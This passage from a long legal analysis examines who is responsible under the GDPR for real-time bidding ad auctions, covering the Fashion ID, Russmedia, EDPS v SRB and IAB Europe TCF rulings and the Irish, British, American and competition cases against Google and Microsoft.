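Michal Bobek, the Advocate General who gave the CJEU a non-binding opinion in Fashion ID before it ruled, worried about where the earlier judgments were leading. If a party became a controller simply by making processing possible, the company that supplied the electricity might be one too. He also doubted that making everyone responsible would protect people better, since in practice nobody might be responsible. SCL's *Door-to-door Preaching and Classification as a Data Controller* (2018), from a British society for technology lawyers, had raised a similar concern about the Jehovah's Witnesses judgment. It described an "Oprah effect", in which everyone who so much as touches data becomes a controller, though it thought the Court's position was more nuanced than that.

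Responsibility could weaken in this way for ordinary reasons. A company that is one of two hundred controllers can assume that another has checked the consent, and its contracts may say so. A regulator with a small staff can't investigate all two hundred, and may pick the easiest to find over the most influential. The ICO found confusion about legal grounds among companies calling themselves controllers, which gives some support to the worry.

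Bobek proposed limiting each party's responsibility to the operations whose purposes and means it effectively helps to decide, according to EUbusiness's summary. The Court adopted much the same limit, which the data protection scholars René Mahieu and Joris van Hoboken later described as a phase-oriented approach. It excludes the power company in the electricity example, because that company has no say in why or how anyone collects visitors' data. It also gives each company duties it can carry out. For example, Fashion ID could put a notice on its own website but could not rewrite Facebook's systems.

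The approach works less well at the end of the chain. The table lists the losing bidder as responsible for the file it keeps, which is fair, since it alone decided to keep the data. But the reader doesn't know that bidder's name, and no company she does know is responsible for that operation. Responsibility also depends on how finely a court divides the process. The publisher is clearly responsible for both collecting the reader's details and broadcasting them if these count as one operation, but if they count as two, it can argue that it isn't responsible for the broadcasting. The Court has given no general rule for dividing a process into operations, so companies have a reason to describe their part as narrowly as they can.

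Even when the process is split into separate operations, the sender must still consider what happens next. The security argument in the 2018 complaints concerns a single operation, the broadcast, so it doesn't depend on the exchange being a controller of every bidder's files. In December 2025 the CJEU accepted similar reasoning in a case about a different kind of advertisement.

### Russmedia and the duty to look ahead

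Russmedia Digital runs a Romanian classified advertising website. On 1 August 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement there that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other sites had already copied it. According to the CJEU's press release *Data protection* (2025), a Romanian court awarded her €7,000, a second court reversed the award because Russmedia was only a host, and a third asked the CJEU for guidance.

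In *X v Russmedia Digital SRL, Inform Media Press SRL* (2025), the Court held that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, along with the person who posted it, even though the company had not written the advertisement and did not know it was false. The judgment relies on the influence test from 2018. Russmedia published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and its terms allowed it to copy them, change them and pass them to partners without giving a reason. The Court also reasoned that a marketplace helps decide the means of publication when it sets the audience, presentation or duration of advertisements. By allowing anonymous posts, Russmedia had made it easier to publish someone's data without their consent.

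A marketplace like Russmedia must therefore identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as data about health or sex life, before publishing them, and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse the advertisement unless the person described has explicitly consented or another exception applies. It must also take measures to prevent other sites from copying advertisements unlawfully. The EU's exemption for companies that merely host other people's content does not release it from these duties.

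The duty about copying matters most for a chain of companies. When Russmedia published the advertisement, it had to consider what others might do with it, although it did not become a controller of the copies on other websites. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, points out that this duty does not impose strict liability, so a marketplace that takes proper measures is not automatically at fault if someone copies an advertisement. Nobody yet knows which measures would be enough.

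An ad exchange seems to meet the test for a controller at least as easily as Russmedia did. It runs the auction for its own profit and chooses who receives each bid request. It could not excuse itself on the ground that the publisher supplied the page address. The judgment also restates that data can be sensitive even when they reveal something only by deduction, and that information about someone's sex life is sensitive even if it is false. False information about someone's health is probably sensitive too, in which case the exchange could not defend itself by pointing out that the Dublin reader was looking up depression for a friend.

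It is less certain that an exchange would have to check for explicit consent before every broadcast. A commentary on LexBlog argues that the judgment rests on very specific facts, including the severity of the harm, and that courts should not extend it to every kind of data. Woods also stresses the role of sensitive data, but notes that many online services have terms as broad as Russmedia's and that the Court seems to have listed its reasons as alternatives, so any one of them might be enough. The health website's bid request involves sensitive data, which matters even on the narrower reading, although disclosing data privately to bidders differs from publishing an advertisement that anyone can see. The case for requiring a check would be much weaker for a request from a page about garden furniture.

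The Court based its ruling on the hosting exemption on the wording of the e-Commerce Directive, which excluded data protection from its scope. Woods observes that the Digital Services Act, which has since replaced the exemption, is worded differently, and that it is unclear whether this would change the result.

### When a code counts as personal data

All these duties apply only if the data is personal. A losing bidder might argue that it isn't a controller because 7f3a91c2 is a meaningless number to it. The CJEU dealt with a similar claim in September 2025, in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks.

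The SRB had taken charge of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, in 2017 and asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that the SRB replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back to them. The SRB then passed comments to Deloitte, an outside adviser. Several people complained that nobody had told them about this disclosure. The EDPS agreed with them, a lower EU court annulled the EDPS's decision, and the CJEU set that court's judgment aside.

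According to Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers*, the Court held that coded data are not personal "in all cases and for every person". Whether they are personal data for a recipient such as Deloitte depends on whether it could identify the people by means it was reasonably likely to use. But Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected their comments. It could, so it had to tell them about the recipient, even if the comments were not personal data in Deloitte's hands.

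This judgment does little for a bidder that has matched its cookies with the exchange's, because the bidder can connect 7f3a91c2 to its own file on the reader. A bidder without such a file has a better argument that it can't identify anyone, although an IP address and a location in the same message weaken it. Only the bidder knows what other data it has, so an outsider can't easily test this claim. The judgment helps the reader more with the publisher's duties, because a publisher that can single her out can't leave the bidders out of its privacy notice just because they receive only codes.

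In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Its text, quoted in IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026), provided that information is not necessarily personal for everyone "merely because another entity can identify that natural person". The Commission presented this as taking account of the SRB judgment. But the proposal also said that information would not become personal for a company merely because a later recipient might be able to identify someone. In a 2023 case, the CJEU had held that a vehicle identification number can be personal data for a carmaker, indirectly, if the carmaker gives it to someone who can link it to an owner. Under the Commission's wording, an intermediary in an ad auction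 could have argued that the codes it forwarded were not personal data in its hands, even if it sent them to bidders who held detailed profiles.

The EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change would significantly narrow the concept of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The member states also opposed the change, and kept the existing definition in the negotiating position that the Council of the EU announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They also want new wording on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes, as the SRB did) and on when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* describes an earlier Council draft that asked the European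 Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, to issue guidance on when pseudonymised data stop being personal.

The Council would also allow some cookies without consent, including those needed to provide a service, measure an audience or keep a device secure. Its examples do not include advertising auctions. Negotiations with the European Parliament cannot begin until Parliament agrees its own position. *Ranking* (2026), by the Austrian privacy campaign group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments that MEPs had proposed to the parts on data protection and online privacy. The GDPR's definition of personal data remains in force in the meantime.

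## Can the author of the rules be held responsible?

IAB Europe answered the complaints of 2018 partly by saying that it wrote rules but ran no auctions. In 2019, Ryan and other campaigners, including the Panoptykon foundation in Poland and Bits of Freedom in the Netherlands, filed a second group of complaints about the TCF itself, which tested this defence. IAB Europe has its only office in Brussels, so the Belgian Data Protection Authority became the lead supervisory authority, the national regulator that runs a cross-border GDPR case and submits its draft decision to the others.

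### How a TC String works

When the Dublin reader clicks "accept all", the consent platform records her choices in a form that hundreds of companies' software can read. It writes a one for each purpose and company she accepts and a zero for each of the others, then converts the digits into a string of letters and numbers. If a string covered only six purposes, consent to the first, third and fourth would give 101100, which the standard coding turns into the letter "s". A real string also records details such as the date and the consent platform that made it, but not her name or IP address.

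The Belgian case concerned version 2.0 of the framework, under which the platform also placed a cookie called euconsent-v2 on her device. According to the Brussels Court of Appeal (2025), which heard IAB Europe's appeal, the platform could keep a string for a single service in storage it chose, or put the string in a shared cookie on consensu.org, a domain belonging to IAB Europe.

The platform makes a string even when the reader refuses everything, because it has to tell the companies that she refused. If the string is personal data, somebody needs a legal ground for recording her refusal and sending it to the companies she rejected.

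The Belgian regulator accepted that nobody had shown the string could identify a person by itself. But it argued that the reader's browser contacts the consent platform's server to load the pop-up, which gives the platform her IP address. The platform can connect that address to the choices she then makes, and the string becomes information about a particular person. The regulator added that the string exists to give companies one user's preferences, so singling her out is part of its purpose.

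IAB Europe replied that it could not make such a connection itself, but its own rules weakened that argument. They required consent platforms to keep records of consent and give IAB Europe access on request. Companies on the framework's list also had to supply any information IAB Europe reasonably asked for when checking their compliance.

### Decision 21/2022

On 2 February 2022 the regulator held that IAB Europe was a joint controller of the TC Strings, had no legal ground for processing them and had told users nothing about its role. It also found the framework insecure. The framework's policies prohibited forging strings, but IAB Europe tested each consent platform's software once, in advance, and had no system for checking individual strings. A platform could therefore forge a string that showed consent to every purpose and every company.

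The regulator fined IAB Europe €250,000 and gave it two months to submit an action plan. Once the regulator approved the plan, IAB Europe would have six months to carry it out and would owe €5,000 for each day of delay. IAB Europe had to find a legal ground for the strings, vet the companies that joined and stop platforms from ticking consent by default. It also had to forbid participants from relying on "legitimate interests", a GDPR ground that lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the person's interests.

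In its boldest finding, the regulator held that IAB Europe shared responsibility for the auction as well as the string, because it was also responsible for what companies did after reading the string. It reasoned that IAB Europe had designed the framework so that publishers and advertising companies could collect consent choices and then use people's data, and that its decisions and theirs complemented each other. Under this finding, IAB Europe, a trade association in Brussels, would have had to answer for the broadcast of the Dublin reader's visit to a page about depression.

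IAB Europe appealed on 4 March 2022 to the Market Court, the section of the Brussels Court of Appeal that reviews regulators' decisions. The court's interim ruling of 7 September 2022 criticised the regulator. *Facts about the Brussels Court of Appeal judgement of 14 May 2025* quotes this criticism at length, although Debusseré and Roex, who wrote it, represented the complainants. The inspectors had written their technical reports before the complainants argued that the string was itself personal data, and the regulator had adopted that argument without investigating it. The regulator had also failed to explain why it was the lead authority. Before deciding what should follow from these faults, the court asked the CJEU whether the string was personal data, and whether IAB Europe was a controller of the string and of what others did later.

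On 11 January 2023, before the CJEU had answered, the regulator approved IAB Europe's action plan, which started the six-month period. The Brussels Market Court's *Tussenarrest van 6 september 2023 van het Marktenhof* (2023), another interim ruling, records that the complainants appealed on 6 February and IAB Europe on 10 February. The regulator then agreed to suspend the deadline, according to PPC Land's *Belgian court hands IAB Europe a major TCF win*. IAB Europe complained that the approval anticipated the CJEU's judgment. That seems right, since the plan assumed the answers to questions the Belgian court had just asked.

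### Why writing the rules was enough

On 7 March 2024, the CJEU held in case C-604/22 that a TC String is personal data if someone can, by reasonable means, link it to an identifier such as an IP address and so identify the user (judgment reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-604/22 / Judgment*, 2024). The Court held that this applied even though IAB Europe needed its members' help to make the link, and noted that the members appeared to be obliged to give that help.

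The Court then applied the influence test from its earlier joint-control cases, which a party can meet without having access to the data. It found that IAB Europe had a purpose of its own, because the framework served to promote and enable the buying and selling of advertising space. IAB Europe also helped decide the means of processing. Its technical specifications set how consent platforms must record a user's preferences, what the string must contain, and how companies must store and share it. These rules were binding, because IAB Europe could suspend a participant that broke them, and the participant would then lose the assurance of GDPR compliance that the framework was supposed to provide. The Court left the Belgian judges to check the facts.

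The finding about purpose is the weaker half of this reasoning. IAB Europe's *CJEU Judgement of 7 March 2024 in TCF Case* (2024) points out that every standards body has an interest in making something useful to its market. Inside Privacy's *CJEU decides the IAB Europe case expanding the concept of controllership* similarly warns that a purpose this abstract could apply to many such bodies and discourage them from developing standards. The blog belongs to Covington, the law firm that represented IAB Europe, but the concern is not limited to the firm's client. Rossi and Keller, in *Are internet standard developing organisations data controllers under the GDPR*, examined the question for internet standards bodies in general, and the same question will arise for those who write the protocols that AI agents use to deal with one another.

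The finding about means largely addresses this worry. A body that publishes a file format for anyone to use does not usually keep a list of approved users, demand their records or expel them. IAB Europe reserved the power to do all three. LexBlog's *EU Court of Justice confirms earlier case law on broad interpretation* (2024) considers the power to suspend members especially important to the outcome. The judgment therefore gives organisations that write rules some reason to do without such powers to avoid joint control, although they would then be unable to discipline companies that misuse their standards.

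IAB Europe also accused the Court of wrongly assuming that a company had to accept the framework to join the association, when several members did not use it at all. The correction is fair but changes little, because the companies that used the framework were bound by its rules whether or not they were members.

On 14 May 2025 the Market Court confirmed the CJEU's provisional view. It cited IAB Europe's published FAQ, in which the organisation described itself as responsible for the framework's policies and list of companies. An organisation can be responsible for a policy document without controlling data, so this evidence proves less than the court suggested. The court argued more convincingly that companies, though free to stay out of the framework, had to process users' preferences in the prescribed way once they joined. It relied on observations by bailiffs and notaries to show that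 this processing happened in practice. It added that only IAB Europe could correct the framework's faults.

IAB Europe tried late in the case to reopen the hearing because an adviser to the CJEU had just published an opinion on coded data in the dispute between the EDPS and the Single Resolution Board. The Market Court refused. The adviser had said that IAB Europe's case was different because the organisation had reasonable means of obtaining the identifying data. The CJEU's judgment in that dispute, four months later, would probably not have helped IAB Europe either, since the organisation had written rules that gave it the right to ask for the missing information.

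### Where responsibility stopped

The CJEU held that joint control over the string does not automatically extend to what websites and advertising companies do with people's data afterwards. It relied on its earlier judgment about the Fashion ID shop and the "Like" button. IAB Europe could be responsible for those later operations only if the evidence showed that it influenced why and how companies carried them out.

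There was a case for holding IAB Europe responsible. The Belgian inspectors noted that it supplied binding lists of the purposes for which companies could use data, so a bidder that asked for consent through the framework had to choose from those lists. The regulator also argued that without the framework, companies could neither obtain nor prove consent for such fast auctions, so the auctions would be unlawful. IAB Europe answered that companies could run auctions without it, and Freshfields, a law firm, notes that OpenRTB does not need the framework to function. The legal and technical points are both sound, because auctions could run without the framework and still be unlawful. But a company that picks a purpose from a list still decides whether to bid, whom to look for and what data to keep.

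The Market Court did not have to choose between these arguments, because it found the regulator's reasoning contradictory. In its 2022 decision, the regulator had held IAB Europe jointly responsible for processing related to the string, but had also written that IAB Europe played a central role in OpenRTB without being a controller there. Its inspectors had said the same, and the complainants had limited their case to the framework. The court also found nothing in the evidence to show that IAB Europe was a controller of processing carried out entirely under OpenRTB.

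For the Dublin reader, responsibility is therefore divided at the point where her string leaves the consent platform for the auction. IAB Europe is jointly responsible with the participants for creating the string and handling it under the framework. It is not responsible for the exchange sending her page address, location and identifier to the bidders, or for what the bidders do next.

No one else in the case answered for that either. The exchanges, publishers and bidders were not parties. The inspectors had excluded IAB Tech Lab, which publishes OpenRTB, and left Google's system, Authorized Buyers, to the Irish regulator. The Belgian regulator stated in 2022 that processing under OpenRTB broke the GDPR's principles of purpose limitation (using data only for the stated reason) and data minimisation (using no more than necessary). But it imposed its penalty for the framework alone and did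 not order any company that took part in the broadcast to stop.

### Who won?

Each side presented the judgment of May 2025 as a victory. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025) emphasised that the court had endorsed the authority's reasoning and confirmed the fine. IAB Europe (2025) announced that the court had confirmed its "limited role". Ryan's organisation, ICCL, published the account by Debusseré and Roex, who wanted to correct reports that the court had annulled the decision.

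| Issue | Belgian Data Protection Authority | IAB Europe | Debusseré and Roex | The ruling itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2022 decision | The court annulled it for procedural reasons | The court annulled it | The court did not annul it, only three points in it | The court annulled it "only because of the procedural defects" |
| The €250,000 fine | The court confirmed it | No mention | The court confirmed it | The court confirmed it |
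| The TC String | IAB Europe is a joint controller | IAB Europe is a joint controller, for this alone | IAB Europe is a joint controller | IAB Europe is a joint controller |
| Processing entirely under OpenRTB | The court rejected joint control | The court rejected joint control | The court did not decide | The court did not endorse joint control, which the evidence did not show |

The regulator's account is the closest to the ruling. The regulator admitted both the annulment and its defeat over OpenRTB, though it began with the points it had won.

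IAB Europe made no false statement about the outcome, but it omitted the fine and the court's findings that it had no legal ground for processing the strings, had failed to inform users and had not secured the strings against forgery. It told readers that the regulator had not properly justified treating the string as personal data, but not that the court had then supplied the justification. The court also ordered IAB Europe to pay €7,848.84 in costs because it had largely lost.

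Debusseré and Roex are right that the annulment was narrow, but they go too far in saying that the court did not annul the decision. The court used the word "annuls" and singled out two points, the unexplained classification of the string and the unexplained choice of lead authority. It then decided both points itself and reached the regulator's conclusions, because Belgian law lets it replace a regulator's decision instead of merely cancelling it. Lexgo's *Brussels Market Court clarifies GDPR roles in AdTech* (2025) therefore describes the fine as "reimposed". The court wrote that it confirmed the sanctions, but since it made its own findings of infringement, the fine no longer depends on the flawed parts of the decision.

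The two lawyers also understate IAB Europe's success on OpenRTB. The court decided the question on the evidence before it and declared IAB Europe's objection well founded to that extent. IAB Europe overstates the point if it means that no regulator could ever prove such influence with better evidence. It had argued that the fine should be reduced because five of the six infringements depended on its supposed responsibility for later processing. The court left the fine unchanged because it found that IAB Europe had broken the law in its handling of the strings alone.

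Ryan made the strongest claim about the ruling. MediaPost's *IAB Europe Data Consent Framework Ruled Illegal By Belgian Court* (2025) quotes him as saying it showed that the consent system used by Google, Amazon, X and Microsoft "deceives hundreds of millions of Europeans". The court found that users received too little information, which partly supports his claim, but it did not find that these companies had deceived anyone. It also judged only version 2.0 of the framework, which IAB Europe had replaced two years earlier, and said it had no jurisdiction over version 2.2. The headline's "Ruled Illegal" therefore applies only to a version no longer in use.

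### Could any pop-up make the auctions lawful?

Michael Veale, one of the 2018 complainants, argued with Midas Nouwens and Cristiana Santos that no consent framework could validly authorise real-time bidding. If they are right, it matters less who is responsible for the TCF, because even the best rules could not fix the problem.

The regulator's findings about version 2.0 support them. Under the GDPR, consent must be specific and informed, so people have to know who will use their data and for what. The regulator found that the descriptions were too general for this and that people could not foresee how widely their data would be shared. The companies could not rely on legitimate interests instead of consent, because the scale of the processing and its possible effects on people outweighed the companies' reasons for it.

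Better wording would help with descriptions that are too general, but it would not reduce the number of recipients. An accurate description of several hundred companies would take hours to read, and a list short enough to read would leave out most of the possible bidders. Even someone who read the whole list could not learn what a losing bidder would later do with her data. The regulator wrote that consent was "currently" inadequate, which left room for improvement. But an improved pop-up seems unlikely to solve the problem of losing bidders without a change to the auction, such as Ryan's proposal to take personal data out of bid requests.

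IAB Europe mainly disputed jurisdiction, saying that the regulator had judged the legal grounds for advertising only because it wrongly treated IAB Europe as a controller of that advertising. The courts agreed that this responsibility was unproven, so a regulator would have to raise the matter with somebody else, but this does not make the reader's consent valid. On the substance, IAB Europe pointed to version 2.2 of May 2023, under which companies may no longer claim legitimate interests for personalising advertising or content. According to PPC Land, the new version also replaced legal text with plainer descriptions and examples, and required publishers and consent platforms to make it easier to withdraw consent. These changes meet several of the regulator's criticisms but do not alter the broadcast.

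No court has ruled on the broader argument. The Market Court quoted the regulator's view that neither consent nor legitimate interests gave the advertising companies a legal ground for processing data, but its own analysis dealt with IAB Europe's lack of a legal ground for processing the string. AdExchanger's *The Legality Of RTB In Europe Has Been Settled* therefore overstates the ruling.

### The framework since the judgment

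After the CJEU's 2024 judgment, ICCL's *European Court of Justice finds IAB Europe responsible for “TCF” consent spam* predicted that the industry would have to "change profoundly". In Privacy Laws & Business' *Court of Justice rules on IAB Europe’s role in real time bidding*, IAB Europe's lawyer, Kristof Van Quathem, said the judgment had no immediate effect on companies using the framework. Events so far have been closer to his view than to ICCL's prediction.

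IAB Europe kept the framework running and released version 2.3 in 2025. The main change addresses a gap in the string, which did not always show a company whether the pop-up had displayed its name to the user. The company therefore could not be sure what a missing "yes" meant. IAB Europe's *TCF 2025 Wrapped & What's Coming Up for the Year Ahead* (2026) explains that every new string must now include a segment listing the companies that the pop-up disclosed. The transition period ended on 28 February 2026. The segment gives companies firmer evidence that a user saw their names, but not that she understood what they would do. IAB Europe has also begun to publish annual reports on its audits of participants, the first covering 2024.

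On 7 January 2026 the Market Court also annulled the regulator's approval of the action plan. IAB Europe had said in May 2025 that it could quickly make the changes needed for its limited responsibility, because the suspended plan already contained them, but it continued its appeal against the approval. IAB Europe (2026) reported that several measures had rested on its supposed responsibility for later processing, and that the regulator had denied it a hearing before approving the plan. The court rejected the complainants' argument that they should have taken part in the procedure.

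The regulator must now make a new decision about the plan, limited to the strings, and appears not to have done so yet. PPC Land reports that the regulator has made advertising technology an enforcement priority for 2026 to 2028. IAB Europe has voluntarily made some of the changes the regulator wanted, including withdrawing the shared consent cookie, but nearly five years after decision 21/2022 it has never had to carry out an approved plan.

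## What became of the cases against the auction operators?

The Belgian courts did not rule on the broadcast of bid requests. Campaigners, consumers and governments have pursued the companies that run the exchanges, bringing cases against Google, and one against Microsoft, before data protection regulators, civil courts and competition authorities. More than eight years after the first complaints, no European regulator or court has decided whether Google's exchange may lawfully send a reader's page address and identifier to its bidders.

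### The British complaint

The ICO acted quickly at first. In its June 2019 report, it found that companies were using sensitive data without the explicit consent the law requires, and it gave the industry six months to improve. In January 2020 it welcomed Google's promises to remove content categories, such as "Mental Health", from bid requests and to audit recipients more closely. Removing the labels helps less than it seems to, because a bidder can learn the same thing from a page address that contains the word "depression". The labels may not have disappeared altogether. According to PPC Land (2026), documents from a later American lawsuit still list interest segments covering health, religion and sexual orientation among the data in Google's bid requests.

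In May 2020 the ICO paused its investigation because of the pandemic, saying it did not want to put undue pressure on any industry. It closed Killock and Veale's complaint later that year but insisted that its wider work on advertising would continue. The two complainants took the ICO to a tribunal. British law lets people ask a tribunal to order the ICO to take proper steps on a complaint, for example if it never replies. In *Killock and Veale v Information Commissioner* (2021), the Upper Tribunal held that this power covers only procedure. Anyone who thinks the ICO reached the wrong result has to seek judicial review, in which a court considers whether the regulator acted lawfully but does not decide the complaint itself.

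Killock and Veale therefore lost without a ruling on the auctions. The ICO resumed its wider investigation in January 2021 and published its expectations for new advertising technology that November, but the investigation ended without an order against any exchange. The ICO had said publicly that companies were breaking the law, but the complainants had no simple way to make it act on its findings.

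### The Irish inquiry

Google has its main EU base in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is its lead supervisory authority. In May 2019 the DPC, on its own initiative, opened an inquiry into Google's exchange. According to a statement that TechCentral quoted, the inquiry would cover "each stage of an advertising transaction" and examine transparency, data minimisation and how long Google keeps data. The statement did not mention security, the main point of Ryan's complaint, though its wording was general enough to include it.

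The DPC decided to finish this inquiry before it took up the complaint. Ryan feared that the inquiry would leave out his points, and he asked the High Court to declare that the regulator had failed to investigate them diligently and within a reasonable time. The DPC replied that finishing the inquiry first would produce a faster and more effective result in the end. The High Court ruled against Ryan in August 2023. ICCL objected in its *Statement on High Court decision on DPC failure to investigate Google's RTB* (2023) that the DPC had put the matter off for five years while the broadcasts continued. The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling the following year. It found the postponement proportionate and "well within the margin of appreciation allowed to a supervisory authority", according to Echo Live's *Court dismisses academic's challenge against DPC over investigation into Google complaint*.

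Between the two Irish judgments, the CJEU held in a German case that courts must be able to fully review a regulator's decision on a complaint. ICCL had been waiting for that ruling, but it was of little use to Ryan because the DPC had not yet decided his complaint. In practice, postponing the complaint protected the DPC from the courts more than rejecting it would have.

The inquiry has also missed its own timetable. Newman (2025), in *Irish Google adtech probe draft conclusion due in early 2026, official says*, reported that Dale Sunderland, one of the three commissioners at the Data Protection Commission (DPC), expected preliminary conclusions in the first quarter of 2026. Newman (2026), in *Irish privacy watchdog seeks to finalize 'legacy' cases in 2026, commissioner says*, reported that on 1 April fellow commissioner Niamh Sweeney was still describing the case as one of the "legacy"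 matters the DPC wanted to wrap up. The DPC's *Annual Report 2025* lists the large cross-border cases that ended that year and those that reached a key stage, and the case on Google's exchange is on neither list. The DPC has announced no decision since.

Google could respond to any preliminary conclusions, and the DPC would then have to send a draft decision to the other European regulators concerned. If one of them raised a reasoned objection that the DPC did not accept, the European Data Protection Board would settle the point.

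The DPC has given one hint about how it sees the facts. Newman (2025), in *Irish Google adtech case differs from smartphone data probe, official says*, quotes an official as saying that Google's system does not disclose precise locations to third parties. It apparently gives bidders only the city. If so, Google's exchange reveals less about the Dublin reader than one that sends her coordinates, but bidders can still tell from the page address what she was reading.

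### A collective action against Microsoft

In May 2025 ICCL brought a case against Microsoft in the High Court, a route that does not depend on the DPC. It was the first case under a 2023 Irish law that lets approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers. Microsoft had bought the advertising exchange Xandr from AT&T. ICCL argues that Microsoft's auctions expose people's data in breach of the GDPR and wants the court to order the company to stop.

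A judge can't set a claim aside for years to run a separate inquiry, as the DPC did with Ryan's complaint, and a court can make a defendant hand over documents. But Irish law largely forbids outside investors from paying for other people's lawsuits, so a campaign group has to find the money itself, and an order against Microsoft would not bind Google. A judgment on the merits probably won't come soon.

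### The American settlement

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so American users relied heavily on Google's promise that "Google does not sell your personal information to anyone", as the plaintiffs' lawyers quote it in Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy's *Historic Settlement with Google to Protect Privacy* (2026). In March 2021 a group of account holders sued, arguing that Google broke this promise each time it sent their data to bidders. Because Google itself had made the promise, they could hold it responsible without dividing responsibility among a publisher, an exchange and two hundred bidders, which had been the difficulty in Europe.

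In April 2024 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to let the plaintiffs claim damages as a class, because a court would have to work out the harm person by person. She also turned down a class seeking only a change in Google's conduct, but allowed the plaintiffs to try again. She clearly thought the complaint had substance. MediaPost's *Google RTB Settlement Gains Final Approval* quotes her as writing that Google "cannot run away from the common question" of whether it made a promise and breaks it billions of times a day. The parties settled in September 2025, before she ruled on that question, and she approved the settlement on 26 March 2026.

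The settlement covers at least 169 million people with active Google accounts in the United States, and possibly more than 200 million. Only the seven named plaintiffs receive money, $15,000 each. Google had to create a setting called the RTB Control, explain it on a web page and email every active American account holder about it. The setting went live on 24 April 2026. When a user switches it on, Google blocks cookie matching and removes the user's encrypted Google identifier, device advertising identifier and IP address from bid requests. The requests then give only a general description of the user's browser, but they still include information about the page.

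This is close to what Ryan proposed in 2018, except that he wanted it for everyone and the settlement offers it only to Americans who ask. Google has therefore shown that it can run its auctions without identifying the reader, although publishers may earn less. The remaining dispute is whether Google should do this by default.

The setting's default matters a great deal. The trade press expected so little from the setting that AdExchanger's *A Programmatic Kill Switch* set out to explain why nobody in the industry was panicking. The judge cited press coverage of this kind in her ruling and called the settlement "adequate, but by no means excellent". Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, was more positive. He told the court that users would have a single choice for all their devices instead of managing several partial ones.

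The single choice may be harder to find and understand than he hoped. PPC Land's *Google's partner ad opt-out exists because a judge said so* (2026) reports that it appears in Google accounts as "Partner ad settings", which is not the name used in the settlement, and that Google already had another setting for personalised ads. Someone could switch off one and wrongly believe that both were off. Timothy Libert, a former Google privacy employee who now runs the auditing company webXray, guessed that Google had launched the new setting in a hurry without connecting it to the old one. He said he would test whether the new setting works as Google describes.

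The plaintiffs' estimates of the settlement's value depend almost entirely on how many people use the control it requires. *BFA Seeks Court Approval of Groundbreaking Settlement in Google Digital Advertising Privacy* (2025), an announcement by Bleichmar Fonti & Auld, one of their law firms, gives a minimum of $1.4 billion to $2.9 billion and a maximum of $18.3 billion to $21.6 billion. Their expert valued the control at $36 a year for each user, and Bloomberg Law's *Google's Real Time Ad Bidding Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026) reports that Google must keep it in place for three years. Over that period, the total would be $18.3 billion if all 169 million people used it and $21.6 billion if 200 million did. So the maximum appears to assume that every account holder in the country switches the control on.

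For the lower estimate, the expert assumed that 8.8% would do so, or about 15 million of the 169 million. At the same price, that gives roughly $1.6 billion. The judge found this too speculative a basis for the lawyers' fees. At a hearing in February 2026, she offered to tie their fees to how many people actually used the control, but they preferred to be paid at once.

She then calculated the fee from the hours the lawyers had worked. They had asked for $128.4 million, about three and a half times what they said those hours were worth. She struck out the cost of a lost appeal and cut the hours for reading documents, because the lawyers had billed for 8.7 ten-page documents an hour and she considered fifty standard. After a further reduction for limited success, they received $21.9 million plus $3.5 million in costs. Her offer would have required someone to count the users, but the lawyers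 did not accept it. There is no public figure for how many people have switched the control on, and the 8.8% remains an assumption.

The settlement contains no finding that Google broke its promise, and it does nothing about data that bidders already hold. But class members gave up little in return, because they can still sue for damages, though probably one by one or in a differently defined class. In February 2026 other plaintiffs filed a new case, *McGrath v. Google*, accusing the company of sending Americans' browsing data through its auctions to businesses linked to ByteDance, Baidu and Temu.

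Google has continued to change what its bid requests contain. On 27 March 2026, the day after the judge approved the settlement, Google began letting app publishers that use its AdMob service include users' full IP addresses, and told them that this would help them earn more from their ad space. Nothing connects the timing with the settlement. The RTB Control is supposed to remove IP addresses for anyone who turns it on, but for other users, app publishers can now send bidders a more exact address than before.

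### What competition law produced

The European Commission imposed the largest penalty for the way Google runs its auctions, fining the company €2.95 billion in September 2025 for favouring its own exchange. It also ordered Google to end the practices and propose a remedy. Google replied in November that it would not sell any part of the business. According to PPC Land's *European Commission releases public Google adtech decision as structural remedies loom*, Google offered to change its conduct instead, including by giving rival publisher ad servers access to its exchange's bids in real time.

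The United States government went further and sought to make Google sell its ad exchange. It sued in January 2023, and in April 2025 a federal judge in Virginia, Leonie Brinkema, held that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges and for publishers' ad servers. The remedy that followed in September 2026 lets Google keep the exchange but imposes rules of conduct, with a technical monitor to check that the company follows them.

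Competition authorities could gather evidence more easily because they were investigating how Google treated bids and prices inside its own systems. The evidence was in Google's records, which they had the power to demand, so they did not need to follow bid requests to losing bidders' servers.

For the same reason, these cases do little for the Dublin reader. The complainants in the European Commission's case were the European Publishers Council, the advertising technology company Equativ and the campaign group Movement for an Open Web. They wanted fairer access to the market. Even a forced sale of Google's exchange would not have reduced the broadcast, because the new owner would have inherited the same bid requests and bidders. Some competition remedies could increase the broadcast, since rivals usually want a dominant company to share more data, while a privacy regulator would want it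 to share less. An outside monitor with access to Google's auction systems might be able to see what data leaves them, but would have no obvious reason to check if it was appointed to protect competitors.

### Why has it taken so long?

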